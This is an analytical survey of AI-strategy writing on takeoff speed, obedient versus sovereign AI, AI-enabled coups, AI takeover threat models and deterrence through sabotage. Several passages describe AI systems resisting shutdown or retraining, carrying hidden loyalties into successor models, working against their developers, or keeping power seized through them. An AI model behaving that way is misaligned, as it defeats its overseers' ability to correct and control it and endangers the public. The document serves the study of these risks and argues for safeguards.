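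Between 2023 and late 2026, Amodei became convinced that AI was accelerating and changed his mind about whether slowing down was worthwhile, but Anthropic's public case for human oversight stayed much the same. If expecting a faster takeoff made people want a sovereign, the company's position should have shifted somewhat in that direction by then. The proposed law instead tries to keep people involved in building each new model.

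Anthropic is only a partial test of the simple explanation, though, because that explanation predicts a preference for a sovereign most clearly when a fast takeoff leaves a single system in charge. Anthropic's proposals assume several companies in several countries near the frontier, and one of its main worries is that less careful developers will catch up if it stops. It did consider that a self-improving model might come to dominate the economy, and it responded by looking for ways to verify and slow development.

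Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer correctable AI. Customers want a model that does what they ask and that its maker can fix, and the company noted in 2023 that alignment research can make models more valuable. A company with the same customers that expected much slower progress would probably have wanted correctable AI too.

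## Fast takeoff with obedient AI: the danger of a human winner

Correctable AI gives power to whoever corrects it, and this matters most if one project gets far ahead of the others. Whoever the AI obeys then has a decisive strategic advantage, which is what worried Bostrom about the operator of a genie. Since 2024, several writers have treated this as a central danger. They all expect the first very powerful AI to give somebody an enormous advantage, but they disagree about what to do. Some want AI to be more obedient, some want it to be less obedient, some want several people to share control of it, and others want nobody to race for the advantage.

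### Why the first powerful AIs may take orders

Alignment researcher Seth Herd argued in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that developers will probably try to make the first AGIs do what they are told. That way, developers would not have to specify human values precisely and permanently, and they could work with the AI as it grew more capable, asking what it planned to do and correcting misunderstandings.

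In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, published that August, Herd gave another reason why AI projects would choose obedient AI. Herd argued that the people in charge like power and somewhat prefer their own values to humanity's combined values, so even a weak technical argument for obedience would give them an excuse to do what they already wanted.

Herd expects a "slow-ish" takeoff. He thinks an early AGI could not use tiny machines to burn the world's GPUs. A project trying to stop all the others would have to hack them and then monitor everyone. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the project's leaders might not dare to try. Obedient AGIs would then spread until many people owned one that could improve itself. Eventually an owner would tell his AGI to hide, build factories underground or away from Earth, and take over. Herd thinks the first owner to do this would probably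 win, because the AGI's abilities would grow exponentially while it was hiding.

The danger rises quickly with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of giving that order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gives it within ten years is about 40% with five owners and over 99% with fifty. Herd thought people might survive for a while with a handful of governments holding such AIs, as they have with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely.

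One reader saw a contradiction between saying that the first attacker wins and saying that a pivotal act is very hard, because a winning attack stops anybody else from building a rival AI. Herd accepted that the same abilities serve both purposes, but he worried about who would use them. He thought decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner might move first.

After this discussion he concluded that the first people to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at some risk. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to give an AI good values, and launch a sovereign before somebody vicious gained control.

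Contrary to the simple explanation, Herd wants a sovereign in the end because he expects a fairly gradual takeoff with many AGIs. He sees obedience as a way of getting there. Another reader thought moving to a sovereign would be a mistake because nobody could undo it. This reader argued that a sovereign would have unforeseen effects, just as the Industrial Revolution changed the climate, and preferred an AI that took its instructions from something like a United Nations commission.

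### Herd's doubts about obedience

By May 2025 Herd thought obedience would be harder to achieve than he had first believed, but also more likely to be what developers tried. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he considers an AI told to fetch coffee. If its strongest goal is to follow its current instruction, then like Bostrom's genie it has a reason to resist an order to stop. Developers could make it care most about following the *next* instruction, but then it has a reason to stay switched on to receive it. Herd therefore suggests ranking its goals so that it shuts down if told to, otherwise stays open to new instructions, and only then fetches the coffee. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack.

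The AI also has to know whose orders count, and what to do if that person dies or if two members of a committee disagree. Anyone who can trick it into accepting false authority gains the same power as its owner. Developers also train the same model to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and these aims can conflict with obedience and with each other. If the AI can remember its own conclusions, it may settle these conflicts in ways nobody predicted.

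A critic thought Herd relied too much on the faults of present language models, since a real AGI should be able to find and repair its own weaknesses. Herd agreed that trickery might stop being a problem. Another reader argued that obedience doesn't resolve conflicts between owners. In this reader's view, training an AI to refuse certain requests makes it refuse them automatically, but it needs to weigh how a request would affect other people, which requires good values fairly soon. Herd had assumed that developers would put instructions first, but accepted that they might try a mixture and that the values might come to dominate.

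Others doubted that anyone can separate obedience from values. If a man who is trying to give up smoking asks for a cigarette, the AI has to decide which of his wishes to serve. Herd replied that an obedient AI can ask him, so it doesn't need to understand his values as perfectly. Another participant asked whether the owner could tell a superintelligent AI to act on its own and do the right thing. Herd thought this would work if the AI understood what "the right thing" meant. If so, the owner of an obedient superintelligence would decide whether to give the one order that made it a sovereign.

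Herd still thinks obedience may be the best realistic option. He would probably vote for it as the target for the first AGI, while protesting that nobody should be building AGI yet. He wants governments to take control of AGI early. He also hopes the United States and China will agree to prevent its spread, as the United States and Russia cooperated to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

### How a few people could seize a country

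Government control of AI gives little protection if the danger comes from the government. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this problem. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and AI could remove that need in three ways.

First, a leader could replace them with AI workers that are loyal to him personally. If the army consists mostly of machines that obey the president, he doesn't have to persuade any soldiers. A faster takeoff makes this easier because legislatures usually take years to write rules. If machines surpass soldiers within a year and a rival country is already automating its army, the president can say there is no time to debate whom the machines should obey.

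Second, somebody could give an AI a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a spy in its engineering team, might train a model to serve everyone normally while secretly working for him. If that model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and a later version may end up running an army. The faster companies build new models, the harder this is to catch, because inspections, like safety reviews, can fall behind.

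Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. A company's leaders might keep their strongest AI in-house and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. Takeoff speed matters most for this mechanism because it determines how much of an advantage a few months' lead gives. The other two could still work in a takeoff lasting decades, since a patient ruler can replace an army gradually.

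A human coup might also help a misaligned AI take power. One participant in the discussion under the report argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily have other people oversee it. An AI with its own goals would then be well placed to keep the power for itself. Preventing coups may therefore reduce the danger from disobedient AI as well as from obedient AI.

### Refusing an order and accepting correction

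Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules now, while nobody knows who would be in a position to stage a coup. AI systems should refuse to help with one, and military systems should obey the law instead of any single person. Independent experts should inspect models for hidden loyalties. Companies should record how their executives use the strongest systems. Several institutions should have access to those systems, so that a legislature or a court has AI as good as the president's.

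An AI that refuses an unlawful order can still be corrigible if it lets people shut it down and retrain it. But if the president can order the retraining, he will start by removing the refusal. The designers could make the AI resist such retraining, but it would then also resist people trying to repair a real fault. For example, it might mistake a lawful state of emergency for a coup and refuse every order until the emergency was over.

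Shared control is a way around this. The AI could accept retraining only if, say, the defence minister, a court and a committee of the legislature all approved. It would remain corrigible to the three together, but none could redirect it alone. This would fail if the president had appointed his friends to all three. It would also be slow, and in a fast takeoff people would be under pressure to skip it.

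### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A group that had seized one country might go on to dominate the others without attacking them. In his Forethought essay, Davidson explains how a country could do this through economic growth. Once machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more machine workers, so a larger economy grows faster. He models a country's output at time t as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its initial output and k sets the pace of growth.

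Take two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k at 0.025. After ten years they produce 4 and 1.3, so the leader's advantage has grown from two to one to three to one. After 19.8 years they produce 200 and about 2, and the leader accounts for 99% of the total. (The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so something else would have to limit its growth by then.)

This assumes that the countries don't trade. If all the countries except the leader trade freely with each other, they grow like a single economy, and the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

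He was most troubled by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. American companies could earn a lot by having their AI teach German factories to build better robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that made America richer. A democracy might not agree to such a ban, but a small group that ran the government and much of the economy through obedient AI could impose it.

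Kokotajlo thought a leader would need much less effort. In the online discussion of Forethought's essay, he argued that engineers without comparable AI would copy new products at ordinary human speed. If the leader was advancing 100 times as fast as normal, their copies would be obsolete by the time they finished. A six-month lead at that pace would equal about 50 years of normal progress, which, by his earlier comparison with military history, would be enough for a small country to defeat a large one.

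Davidson replied that other countries would have powerful AI too, perhaps bought from one of the leader's competitors. Software progress would also eventually run out, and those countries could then catch up in AI with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo expected factory building to overlap with the software explosion, and doubted that the leader would leave its rivals alone for that long. A government that expects a rival to catch up in six months has good reason to ask its superintelligence how to slow that rival down.

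They also disagreed about how much other companies could demand from the leading AI company. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Davidson thought it could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-place AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for its own suppliers.

Davidson eventually agreed that the leader would win if it owned more than half of the world's useful machinery within six months of software progress running out. He wasn't sure anyone could build that quickly, since machinery might have to double in less than three months. Kokotajlo called the account of industrial growth in *AI 2027* an "extremely unconfident best guess". The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast factories can multiply after AI takes off, which the software forecasts described earlier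 don't cover.

### Who commands the AI in *AI 2027*

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows what this danger could look like if alignment succeeds. OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, finds evidence that its most advanced AI is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials decides to slow down, and researchers go back to an older model and build safer successors whose reasoning they can read. To preserve the American lead, the president transfers most of the computing power of OpenBrain's domestic rivals to OpenBrain.

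The new AIs follow orders, but it isn't clear whose. The document that specifies their behaviour is vague and seems to put the company's leadership in charge. Some insiders daydream about ruling the world, and a few of them could give the AIs a hidden loyalty during training. Other insiders stop this, partly because they fear prison if somebody else takes control. They add more internal reviews and let more people see how colleagues use the AIs and when anyone plans to change the specification. The would-be dictators lose the argument because they don't yet have an aligned superintelligence to help them win it. From then on, the committee holds ultimate power.

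The safeguards work only because the insiders adopt them before the AIs are superhuman, and slowing down gives them the chance to do so. If they had waited, whoever controlled the AIs could have out-argued or out-planned everyone else. But the safeguards mainly protect committee members from one another, and people outside the committee have no comparable way to stop its members from acting together.

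Kokotajlo does not recommend the slowdown ending, although it is the scenario's good ending. In a September 2025 interview with podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, he called it a "terrifying path". If one to five companies each ran up to three top AIs, each copied a million times, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything, and somebody would have to choose their values. He wanted democratic processes to make that choice, and he hoped that early regulation and international agreements could spread the takeoff across a great many projects. He gave a good future of roughly this kind a 25 to 30% chance.

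### Sabotage as deterrence

Other governments might act before they know who commands the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it would let that country dominate its rivals. Making the AI more obedient may reduce the risk of losing control, but it does not reassure a Chinese government that fears an AI under American orders.

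They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to the nuclear standoff, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it. A rival might begin by spying, then have an insider secretly corrupt the AI's training, then openly hack a data centre's cooling system, and finally bomb the building. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage it in the meantime.

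Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer by announcing in advance what they would attack, building data centres far from cities, and letting one another inspect their projects. AI inspectors might one day confirm that a site is following the rules without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states a reason to negotiate.

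A fast takeoff makes sabotage harder to time. A secret compound in the desert would be visible to satellites, but a software explosion on existing chips needs no new building and might be over in months. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could still find out, since a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or Slack would let them into most AI companies. But a government that isn't sure its spies will notice in time has a reason to strike early, perhaps at a data centre that is only running chatbots. Inspections would reduce that risk, provided states agreed to them before takeoff began.

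### A race that defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions used to support an American race to superintelligence count against racing. The assumptions, which the paper accepts for the sake of argument, are that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

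If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. America gains no lead if China can steal the results, but keeping them secret may lead China to use force instead. The advantage is also likely to be decisive only if the AI improves extremely quickly, which leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even if a project avoided war and kept control of its AI, the people controlling it would have the same military advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. Katzke and Futerman compare the AI to a soldier who should refuse illegal orders, and think it would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes public debate, which a secret race would prevent.

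Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China would both hold back from building superintelligence if each could trust the other to do so, but they don't claim that governments will hold back by default. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If Americans consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, the United States should build it.

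In the paper's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table has these last two numbers the other way round, but its argument only works with them in this order.) If America thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). America should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%.

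That low threshold depends on the chosen numbers. If America's payoff for holding back while China races is −50 instead of 0, America has to be at least 86% sure that China will hold back too. A government that fears losing this much will need strong evidence that its rival has stopped, so the proposal depends on whether inspectors can provide it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic, because a project to build superintelligence would need a lot of energy and equipment and should look quite different from ordinary commercial AI.

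Herd also fears what a human winner could do, but he doubts the developers will wait. If somebody is going to build the AI anyway, he would rather the developers be able to stop and correct it, even though this gives them more power. Katzke and Futerman don't have to choose between an AI that obeys a potential dictator and one that nobody can correct, because they think governments can still avoid the race.
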